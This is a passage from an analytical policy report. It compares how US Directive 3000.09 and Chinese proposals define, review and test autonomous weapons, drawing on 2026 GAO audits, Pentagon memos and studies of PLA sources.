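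The Chinese ban would not cover the drone, which meets only the lethality criterion. A human can intervene and end the mission, the drone attacks only radars, and it does not learn. It would count as acceptable if operators could suspend it at any time, including when an enemy jams the radio link.

The table shows what happens when one feature of the original drone changes and the others stay the same.

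| Version | US category | Senior US review | Chinese criteria met | Covered by Chinese ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes | 1 | No |
| Operator picks the particular radar | Semi-autonomous | No | 1 | No |
| No recall | Autonomous, without supervision | Yes | 2 or 3 | No |
| Learns in the field | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, and again after substantial changes | 1 or 2 | No |
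| Attacks people | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes | 1 or 2 | No |

If the drone can't be recalled, it falls into a different American category but needs the same approvals. It also can't qualify for the escort exemption, which requires an operator who can intervene. Reviewers would have to verify that the drone breaks off by itself when it can't finish within the intended time and area, because it couldn't get further instructions from an operator. They would also have to reconcile the design with the Pentagon's ethical principle that AI systems should have the ability to "disengage or deactivate" when they behave in unintended ways, which an automatic shutdown might satisfy.

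Under China's definitions, a drone that cannot be recalled is lethal and impossible to stop. It is also autonomous, unless the human decision to launch it counts as control. The ban does not cover it, because it attacks only radars and does not learn, but it does not count as acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China's paper does not explain what states should do about weapons that fall between the two categories.

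If the drone learns in the field, it stays in the same American category but could fall outside its approval. The Pentagon must review a weapon again if the weapon's algorithms or intended targets change substantially from what officials approved. A drone that kept changing its criteria for identifying targets would be very hard to field under that rule. Under the Chinese text, learning meets the evolution criterion only if the result exceeds human expectations. A drone that got better at recognising one type of radar would probably not meet that criterion, while one that learned on its own to attack mobile-phone masts might.

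A drone that attacks people needs senior approval in the United States, just as the original does. The escort version would lose its exemption if it attacked people, because the exemptions cover only attacks on equipment. Neither text forbids autonomous attacks on people. China suggested that CCW experts distinguish anti-personnel weapons from anti-equipment weapons, but did not propose a stricter rule for either. A drone that reliably attacks only enemy soldiers meets one of China's five criteria. If it can't tell soldiers from civilians, it might meet two, and it would no longer be acceptable because it could not comply with humanitarian law.

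The Chinese ban would not cover even a drone that attacked soldiers, learned in unexpected ways and could not be recalled, unless it also killed indiscriminately. The American directive would not ban that drone outright either, but senior officials would have to approve it or waive the review.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the US military approved a revised joint targeting doctrine, which sets out the procedures for deciding what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that faster warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

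A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future, but the official did not promise that the present arrangement will last. The official also did not say which decisions are critical, and must have been leaving out the defensive weapons that the directive exempts from senior review, which can select and engage targets on their own. Perhaps the Pentagon regards those weapons as older automation rather than AI.

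The doctrine does not appear to loosen any rule. An AI system that starts attacks while a human monitors it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which the directive already permits, and it could also fit China's description of an acceptable weapon. But American planners now describe such systems as the likely next step. They also warn against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and keep commanders responsible for following the law of war. They call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the doctrine contains none.

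Foreign journalists rarely get to review Chinese documents of this kind, so the episode makes the gap look wider but reveals little about its actual size.

### Whether the definitions leave both countries' weapons alone

Both governments have chosen wording that doesn't force them to give up weapons they are building. Mako argues that China's definition excludes many of the systems Beijing is developing because a weapon must meet all five of its criteria. The US directive allows senior officials to stop a particular weapon, but it does not rule out any type of autonomous weapon in advance. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an American effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, which could go ahead if those officials approved it.

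The usual defence of a vague standard is that one policy has to fit many different weapons. A rule that an operator must approve every target might suit a drone over a city, but it could leave a ship unable to defend itself against twenty missiles at once. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that their standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. China also wants rules that vary with the scenario and the degree of autonomy.

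This is a good argument for some flexibility, but not for as much as the two texts contain. The directive's exemptions show that the Pentagon can write fairly precise rules for special cases. They cover the defence of ships and bases, provided that an operator can intervene and the targets are not people. The Pentagon could similarly require human approval for autonomous attacks on people, with an exception for defence if it needed one. China could propose a ban on all lethal autonomous weapons that nobody can stop, since its own description of acceptable weapons already excludes them. Neither government has made such a proposal, probably because each wants to keep its options open.

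Flexible wording also makes the outcome depend more on the people who apply it. In the United States, named officials must decide whether an autonomous weapon allows for appropriate human judgment, though they don't have to publish their reasons. The PLA may have officials who do the same, but Mako notes that China discloses very little about its weapons reviews.

### Why targeting software escapes both definitions

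Both texts are about weapons, so they leave out software that only recommends targets, such as Maven. Suppose the Pentagon split the radar drone's job among an unarmed drone that finds the radars, software that ranks them and recommends one, and an officer who approves the recommendation and fires a missile. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones or to systems that are not weapons, and the missile is only semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target. The strike would not need senior approval under the directive, even though machines did nearly all of the finding and choosing.

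The Chinese ban would not cover this arrangement either. China wants the talks to focus on platforms with a lethal payload, which software does not have, and it sees no humanitarian concern in autonomous reconnaissance drones. The officer's approval also means the arrangement does not meet the autonomy criterion.

The software can still strongly influence who dies. If it examines 4,000 objects and shows an officer 40 of them, the officer can reject any of the 40 but will probably never think about the rest. If it labels a clinic as a command post, the officer may have no independent way to notice the error. Such software might also prevent mistakes. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope software will automatically check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a human to review.

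Directive 3000.09 requires tests of AI inside weapons but does not cover standalone targeting software, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* was too broad in reporting that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. The boundary between the two may also move. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, and its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. Just Security finds it unclear where agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit in the directive's categories.

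Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, want the Pentagon to change the definition. In *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that people read the current one as if only the drone or missile could be the weapon, when the software commanding it may make the lethal decision. Their definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or in the software that directs it. That would include a program that runs a drone swarm by itself, but not Maven as long as an officer approves each target. However, they also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

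GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW experts' draft of December 2025, has a similar limit. It describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", which could include software connected to a missile launcher. But the combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention, so an officer's approval could again take it outside the definition. A rule that covered decision-support systems would have to regulate the approval itself, for example by specifying what evidence an officer must see and how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Chinese paper sets such a requirement.

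## Testing and review in the United States

Directive 3000.09 leaves senior officials to decide whether an autonomous weapon allows enough human judgment, but it gives them a fairly detailed list of things to check first. It also requires tests of every weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including those that don't need senior approval. The process is demanding as written, but two audits from 2026 raise doubts about whether the Pentagon has enough people to carry it out.

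### The text in force

The current public version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, making the revision due by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. Because the 2012 and 2023 versions were both public, the revision is most likely late rather than finished and kept internal, and the 2023 steps apply until it is published.

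NSPM-11 orders the update but does not seem to remove any of the directive's steps by itself. In a letter of 12 June to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego quoted two of its aims, to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial or open-source AI. Neither aim specifies which barriers to remove. The Pentagon could meet the first by merging two forms or by abolishing the senior review, which would have very different effects on safety. It could not use the revision to drop its reports to Congress on autonomous weapons, because a statute requires them.

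### Two approvals

Under the Department of Defense directive, a service that wants the drone described earlier, which circles over a coast and dives onto any radar it detects, must first work out whether the drone needs senior approval. A working group with members from the policy, legal, testing and AI offices can advise. If the service concludes that a weapon is exempt, it should document this before development and again before fielding.

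This drone is not exempt, so three officials must approve it before "formal development": the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. Engineers may have spent years on the underlying technology by then, so the first approval does not cover early research.

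At this stage the officials mostly examine the drone's design and the plans for using it. They check that the design keeps each attack within the intended time and area. The design and plans must also account for risks to anything that is not a target, such as the radar at a civilian airport.

The drone needs a second approval before fielding. For this review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the officials now look for results. The table shows how the main checks change.

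| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Failures and tampering | The design reduces the risk | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | The programme has a plan | Tests cover realistic conditions and enemy action, and show that developers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
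| AI ethical principles | The programme has plans to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |
| Operators | No separate check | Trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off |

The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, even if the weapon is officially a prototype. A service that sends the drone to war therefore can't avoid the second review by calling it an experiment. Genuine tests and exercises do not count as fielding.

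### What the tests must cover

The directive requires both verification and validation. In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is right for the job. For example, a drone designed to attack anything that transmits in a certain frequency band passes verification if it does this perfectly, but it still fails validation if fishing boats transmit in the same band.

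The weapon then goes through developmental tests, which help engineers find and fix faults, and operational tests, which show how it performs when troops use it in realistic conditions. Testers must allow for opponents who adapt, for example by switching off their radars or setting up decoys. They must also try to break into the software and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". An example would be two drones that each mistake the other's signal for a radar.

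Testing continues after the first round of operational trials. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the programmes it assesses, can require the services to keep collecting data. When developers change the software, testers must check that the change has not damaged any critical safety feature.

The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A single limit would make little sense, since the tolerable error rate could be much lower over a city than over open sea. But without published thresholds, an outsider who learned that a weapon had passed would not know how many mistakes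 officials had accepted.

The legal review covers domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Lawyers must review every purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including the exempt ones. They assess the weapon and its intended use, so their approval does not make any particular strike lawful.

### Exemptions, waivers and the missing count

Some weapons, such as guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, are exempt only from the senior review. They still need tests and a legal review. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber tools.

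Any of the four senior officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence for a waiver in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver lifts only the requirement for senior approval and the checks that go with it. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. In practice, this would leave the service that wants the weapon to judge whether its own tests were good enough.

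The Pentagon does not seem to publish how many weapons senior officials have reviewed, how many they rejected, or how many waivers the deputy secretary granted. Congress should have some of these figures from the waiver notices and annual reports that the law requires.

Even a published count of reviews would be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that the services are building few autonomous weapons, that they design weapons to stay within the exemptions, or that they interpret the definitions so that fewer weapons need review. The last is a real possibility, since Just Security argued in July 2026 that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A list of the weapons the services had judged exempt, with the reasons, would be more useful. The Pentagon could probably compile one, because the services are supposed to document each decision.

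### Principles and tenets

The senior officials must also check a weapon's AI against five ethical principles that the defence secretary adopted in February 2020. Under these principles:

- Staff remain responsible for AI and use it with appropriate judgment and care.
- The Pentagon takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- The relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and design.
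- Each system has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- Staff can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defence issued a memorandum with six "foundational tenets" for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust in AI, developing and buying AI, validating requirements, cooperation inside and outside the Pentagon, and the workforce. In 2022 the Pentagon turned the tenets into a plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, and assigned its 64 "lines of effort" to various offices.

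The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed an audit of the subject for GAO, Congress's audit agency, described them as a memo and "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. But she said the Pentagon had signalled that its staff should implement them.

Weapons are a partial exception. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with both the ethical principles and the 2022 plan, which gives them more force than a memo would. The directive doesn't cover standalone targeting software, so an office that ignored the tenets when building such software would not violate it.

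The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible AI" somewhat, adding that it should use models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit Czyz directed.

### The audit of October 2026

GAO published this audit on 14 October 2026. A Senate committee requested it in 2024, before the current administration took office. As of February 2026, the Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases, or specific situations in which it uses AI. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, such as military services and defence agencies, about one selected use case each. The cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

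Most respondents reported at least initial steps to apply the tenets, but three of the results that KJZZ reported are less reassuring:

| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| The team had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment | 6 |
| Requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether the system would have continuous monitoring after deployment | 3 |

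The first result may be the least worrying, even though it sounds the worst, because nearly every military system carries some operational risk and a team that has identified the risk can address it. It would be more useful to know whether the other four teams looked for risks and found none, or never looked.

The second is more serious. Requirements state in writing what a system must do, and testers design their tests around them. If nobody turns a tenet into a requirement, a system can fail to meet the tenet and still pass every test. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) states this result slightly more strongly, reporting that the four respondents said *no* requirements for their case matched the tenets. That probably means the teams wrote requirements without the tenets in mind, not that the requirements contradicted them.

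Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may not have planned for monitoring yet. The lack of a plan would be much more troubling for a system already in use.

GAO's sample of ten cannot show how common these problems are. GAO selected the cases instead of drawing them at random, and taking one from each organisation gives an office with five projects the same weight as one with a hundred. Even if the sample had been random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent, or roughly 45 to 280 of the 378 use cases.

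A few exceptions in the sample are still enough to disprove a claim that every project follows the tenets. The officials were also describing their own projects, so they had some reason to present them favourably. But the survey didn't test the systems, so its answers don't show that any particular system is unsafe.

GAO's findings about the central office don't depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Division, part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, is supposed to help the rest of the Pentagon apply the tenets. As of February 2026, it had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort from the 2022 plan remained incomplete as of April. These vary in importance, and one of the first that the Pentagon finished was appointing people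 to lead the work, so the number incomplete doesn't measure danger.

The council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four organisations told GAO they had problems during the break that more collaboration could have eased. The meetings stopped before the change of administration in January 2025, so the new leadership cannot fully explain the break.

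GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication. There is reason to doubt that it will, because officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on two older recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The Pentagon would have to specify which organisations handle which AI tasks, and make someone responsible for identifying its AI workforce by a set date.

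The reorganisation may also make the division less independent. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. Michael has argued for more autonomy in drone swarms, and autonomous weapons need his approval before formal development. The staff who promote responsible AI now work for someone whose main job is to advance new technology, though he may be willing to reject a bad weapon.

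### Fewer independent testers

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has lost staff too. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to reduce its workforce and eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by law. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that year, most of them presumably not AI weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests.

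The cuts fell partly on "action officers", the staff who assess individual programmes. Those who remained told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The office's access to test data was also disrupted for about two months when work on a support contract ended.

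This testimony comes from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO did not count faulty weapons that went undetected. Still, the action officers do the work, so they are well placed to notice when they can't keep up. GAO itself concluded that the reductions limit how many programmes the office can oversee and how closely.

Oversight is thinnest for programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that speeds up weapons buying by skipping some of the usual steps. As of February 2026, the test office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. Measuring how much of the shortfall the cuts caused would require the figure from before them. Action officers also worried that the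 services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

Directive 3000.09 is meant to prevent this by requiring the same rigorous tests for autonomous weapons regardless of how the Pentagon buys them or whether the test office oversees them. That rule has not changed since 2025, but the number of outsiders available to check that a service followed it has.

### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of equipment that stops drones over American bases and other sites. Officials who handle requests for this equipment must treat any delay as an operational risk, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026). A corrected copy dated 5 November requires them to record every denial, as well as every delay, as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates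 counter-drone work, Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

Much of the memorandum is about reducing waiting times, in ways that do not obviously weaken any tests. Hegseth gave the Pentagon's chief information officer 30 days to review how the armed forces request radio frequencies. He also wanted a single process for authorising software and networks, which would cut the wait from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed their tests. The task force will keep a shared collection of hazard assessments, which could save each base from writing its own from scratch.

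The rule about denials is riskier. Suppose a safety officer rejects a jammer because it could interfere with aircraft landing nearby. Her decision goes on record as a risk of inaction, even if it was correct. The records would be quite useful if officers also had to record the risks of each approval, but a record of only delays and denials would mostly pressure them to approve.

The corrected copy also removed a deputy general counsel's role in coordinating legal reviews before fielding. Lawyers must still do the reviews, but completed reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force, which is under orders to move quickly. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

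The memorandum probably has little effect on the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Much counter-drone equipment, including jammers, is already exempt, and some uses no AI. The same approach would matter much more if the Pentagon applied it to weapons that search for targets.

### Whether slow approval costs more lives

The administration argues that caution can also harm people. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. He wrote in the counter-drone memorandum that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

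Delaying a defensive system for review can lead to more deaths than the review prevents. Suppose a base in a war zone suffers one drone attack a month, each attack kills two people on average, and a new defence would stop half of the attacks. A six-month review would then lead to about six more deaths. If the review had a 10 per cent chance of preventing the defence from shooting down a friendly helicopter with twelve people on board, it would save 1.2 lives on average, so the base should get the system immediately. But if the base were attacked only once every five years, the delay would lead to about 0.1 deaths on average, and the review would be well worth doing.

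The case for speed is therefore strongest for defences that troops under attack need now. The directive's exemptions and waiver already cover many of these. The case is weaker for an offensive weapon meant for a war that may never happen, because spending a few more months on testing in peacetime does far less harm.

Critics reply that a rushed weapon can also damage American power. Gallego warned in his letter that friendly fire or civilian deaths could lead allies to withdraw access to their bases or airspace. An adversary might even manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. He gave no example of this happening with an autonomous weapon, and he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the danger. The calculation above leaves out this plausible risk.

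Gallego also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on autonomous weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Joint Staff says its revised targeting doctrine pays more attention to reducing such harm. However, doctrine has little effect without people to apply it. In September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that recent events had increased their concern that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

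The two sides disagree less about delays that involve no testing. Waiting four months for a radio frequency doesn't make a weapon safer, so critics have little reason to defend the wait. An administration that wants speed also has little reason to leave seven of ten responsible AI posts empty. The Pentagon's 2022 plan presented responsible AI as a way to adopt the technology faster, because troops hesitate to use systems they don't trust. Cutting testers may save money, but the remaining staff must either take longer over each weapon or examine it less carefully.

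## Testing and review in China

China does not appear to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09, an audit of a military AI programme, or the result of a legal review of a weapon. It does have regulations on testing military equipment, and some of its standards and some articles by its testers are public. Most of these documents concern weapons in general, and none shows how a particular AI system performed in tests.

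### What is not public

One sign that no Chinese directive is public is that the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian does not cite one where it would be relevant. His military chapter in the Tsinghua University collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how the two countries restrain their riskiest uses of AI. For the United States, he describes Directive 3000.09 and its senior reviews. He calls China's approach "somewhat more explicitly regulatory", but all his examples are diplomatic papers, such as the Global AI Governance Initiative.

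This is decent evidence that the PLA has not published such a directive, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't have one, because Qi may lack access to internal rules or may not be free to mention them.

The Central Military Commission has an audit office, but it does not seem to publish anything about AI programmes. Outsiders therefore can't know whether China has a military responsible-AI team or, if it does, whether that team has three staff out of ten, as the Pentagon's did.

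China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 of the protocol requires it to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews or explain how they conduct them, so China could comply fully and still disclose very little.

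### The PLA's rules for testing equipment

On 10 February 2022, Xi Jinping signed an order issuing the main rule, the Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment, according to Grevatt (2022) of the defence publisher Janes. Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022) calls it the "fundamental rule" for this work and says it covers basic tasks, contents and management. The full text does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it mentions AI, who can waive a test, or what happens to a weapon that fails.

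Xi has since issued at least three related sets of rules, all reported by Xinhua. The first covers the supervision of procurement contracts (*Xi signs order to promulgate rules on regulating military equipment procurement contracts*, 2022). The second covers supplying, managing and repairing equipment (*Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on supporting military equipment*, 2024). The third covers research, including quality control, acceptance procedures and safety (*Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research*, 2025).

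| In force from | Subject | Articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 February 2022 | Test and appraisal | 56 |
| 20 March 2022 | Procurement contracts (interim rules) | 35 |
| 1 December 2024 | Supply, management and repair | 92 |
| 1 March 2025 | Research | 49 |

These 232 articles show that the PLA has formal rules for most of a weapon's life, but not how strict those rules are. The 2025 regulations, for instance, aim for high quality, efficiency and low costs. These aims can conflict, since a long series of trials in bad weather improves quality but costs a lot of money, and Xinhua's summary doesn't indicate which should take priority.

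In Chan's *China’s military ‘gets final say on weapons’ with new combat-readiness rules*, Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a military think tank in Beijing, said the 2022 test rules let the PLA make the final decision because it is the customer. He said the PLA can now also test weapons on its own initiative and take part in developing them. If he is right, a state-owned manufacturer should find it harder to pass its own product. But giving the PLA the final decision doesn't protect a tester from a general who wants the weapon, as an independent test office is meant to do in the United States.

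### Who runs the trials

The Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission manages Chinese weapons development. According to Cheung (2019) in *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, it replaced an older department at the end of 2015 and received a mandate for "centralized unified management" of armaments. The same reforms set up central structures for test and evaluation. Cheung adds that the new department inherited an industry modelled on the Soviet command economy, a fragmented bureaucracy and chronic problems in managing projects.

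The services also have their own testers. Science and Technology Daily (2023), a state newspaper, profiled Cui Zigang, who tests underwater weapons for the navy. Weapons must pass his unit's tests before delivery to the troops, and he joked that his job is to offend people. The navy was once adding a new torpedo to a submarine in active service, so the testers had only a short time with the boat. The test plan met the formal requirements, but Cui objected because he thought the method for checking the system's backup functions was too simple.

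A state newspaper printed this story to praise him, which shows that the state treats a tester who raises objections as a role model, but not how Chinese testers usually behave. The story also describes a common problem, in which a plan meets every written requirement and still misses a fault.

After a weapon passes its trials, the PLA also inspects what the factory delivers. A Chinese military standard, GJB 3677B (2023), sets out how military representatives, the PLA officers who deal with contractors, should inspect new and repaired equipment. The Equipment Development Department's contract supervision bureau proposed the standard. It cites the 2022 contract rules by order number, so at least in this case, an outsider can trace a Chinese regulation to the instructions for applying it.

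The standard does not seem to be specific to AI, and this kind of inspection has limited value for software. Suppose a factory delivers 500 drones and an officer inspects 50. If 10 per cent of the drones have a loose cable, he will almost certainly find at least one of them. But if the target-recognition software mistakes fishing boats for landing craft, all 500 drones have the same fault, and he will find it only if one of his checks involves a fishing boat. The earlier trials must therefore catch nearly all the errors that matter most for AI.

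### Standards and simulations for AI

The closest public equivalent to a Chinese test standard for military AI may be *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional association. Its drafters came from Beihang University and several defence-industry bodies, including the ordnance industry's software evaluation centre and an institute of the state shipbuilding group. But it is a voluntary association standard and covers complex intelligent systems in general, not just military ones. Parts of it, such as the tests for fairness between groups of users, are more relevant to civilian uses such as banking than to weapons.

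Under the standard, an evaluator scores a system on nine properties. These include whether outsiders can observe its internal state, whether they can reproduce its results, and whether they can inject faults on purpose. Most of the measures are simple ratios, such as the number of planned attack methods that the testers actually tried. The evaluator converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the measures within each property, with weights that experts choose for that system. The overall index is then

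TI = W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + W₉S₉,

where S is the score for a property, W is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. A system with an index of at least 0.9 gets an A. One between 0.7 and 0.8 gets a C, which means it meets the basic requirements, and anything below 0.6 gets an E.

The index measures how easily people can test a system, so a dangerous system could still get an A. A team can also score higher by planning to test fewer kinds of attack. If it plans ten and tries eight, it scores 80 per cent, but if it plans three and tries all three, it scores 100 per cent. Cui's objection about the submarine would also apply here.

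The standard is unevenly drafted. It defines "test data contamination probability" as the number of times the system *avoided* contamination, divided by the number of test runs, so a perfectly clean system has a contamination probability of 100 per cent. Still, its list of techniques is sensible and up to date, and includes inputs designed to fool the software, missing sensors, and unfamiliar conditions for systems that learn by trial and error. Someone in China's defence industry evidently knows what a good test of AI would involve, but the standard does not show whether the PLA runs such tests.

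PLA testers are also interested in replacing some live trials with simulations. In 2019 Wang Zhi, who worked on test and evaluation in a PLA unit in Beijing, recommended better regulations, management, facilities and staff for operational tests of electronic warfare equipment. Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, proposed building digital models of the equipment, terrain and environment. Their method repeats modelling, testing and verification to make the models more credible. They tried it on one unnamed piece of equipment and reported that digital tests were quicker, cheaper and easier to run than tests of the real equipment.

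A simulation can run a thousand attacks overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. But Zhong and colleagues do not list finding more faults among the advantages in their abstract, and a simulated radar has only the weaknesses that someone thought to model. Euronews (2026) reported that analysts O'Donnell and Sam Bresnick both concluded that China's AI-assisted weapons have never been used in a real conflict and rely on combat simulations instead.

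China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the PLA has had fewer chances to discover where its simulations are wrong. This lack of combat experience is not evidence of careless testing.

### What studies of Chinese sources have read

Three studies have looked at large numbers of documents by or about the PLA. None of them observed a test or a Chinese crew working with an AI system, so they can't show how quickly operators accept a machine's recommendation.

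For CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 journal articles in full and made detailed logs of the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities without PLA ties wrote 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) draws on procurement requests. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, who work with the American research organisation RAND.

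| Study | Documents | What it could not see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSET, *Roadblocks* | 130 articles from 2020–22, 59 of them logged in detail | Secret work, censored articles, anything after 2022 |
| CSET, *Wish List* | More than 9,000 requests from 2023–24, a large subset of them checked by hand | Classified requests; it found none for major weapons |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, plus officers' public statements | Anything the PLA kept out of print |

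The *Roadblocks* articles contain the most about testing. They generally agree that tests are essential for trusting AI, and several complain about how China conducts them. Some point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and that trials are expensive and can be dangerous. Others say it is hard to measure how "intelligent" a system is. Their proposals include standard datasets for testing AI in missiles, dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment, and rules for testing swarms. A recurring proposal is to test each component by itself before testing the combined system, because a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm.

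They also worried about data and sensors. Some wrote that China had no proper standards for collecting and managing military data. Others noted that sensors have trouble telling military from civilian ships in crowded waters, or that decoys and camouflage can fool them. Poor sensors put civilians at risk even if the software works perfectly.

Two features of the study may make Chinese testing look worse than it is. Bresnick concentrated on the 59 articles because they discuss problems, while the other 71, more than half of the total, did not discuss such barriers. He also treated recommendations as evidence of weakness, because Chinese experts can damage their careers by criticising the PLA openly. That is a reasonable way to read cautious writers, but it counts a proposal for a better test site as a complaint about the existing ones. Censorship could make testing look better than it is,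 since the harshest articles may never have been published.

The *Wish List* is more recent, and it is closer to what the PLA does because a procurement request usually comes from a unit that wants to buy something. The requests often gave suppliers only three to six months, and many involved small sums. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

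CSET reads the short deadlines as a sign of experiments and prototypes, so six months for a system like that may be less alarming than it sounds. A prototype can be built quickly and still go through years of trials before troops get it. The Pentagon's directive also doesn't require senior approval for early research. The requests would be far more informative if they showed how long the PLA waits between receiving a prototype and fielding it. Other researchers can't easily check CSET's reading, because the requests are no longer online and CSET left out citations to them because they are sensitive.

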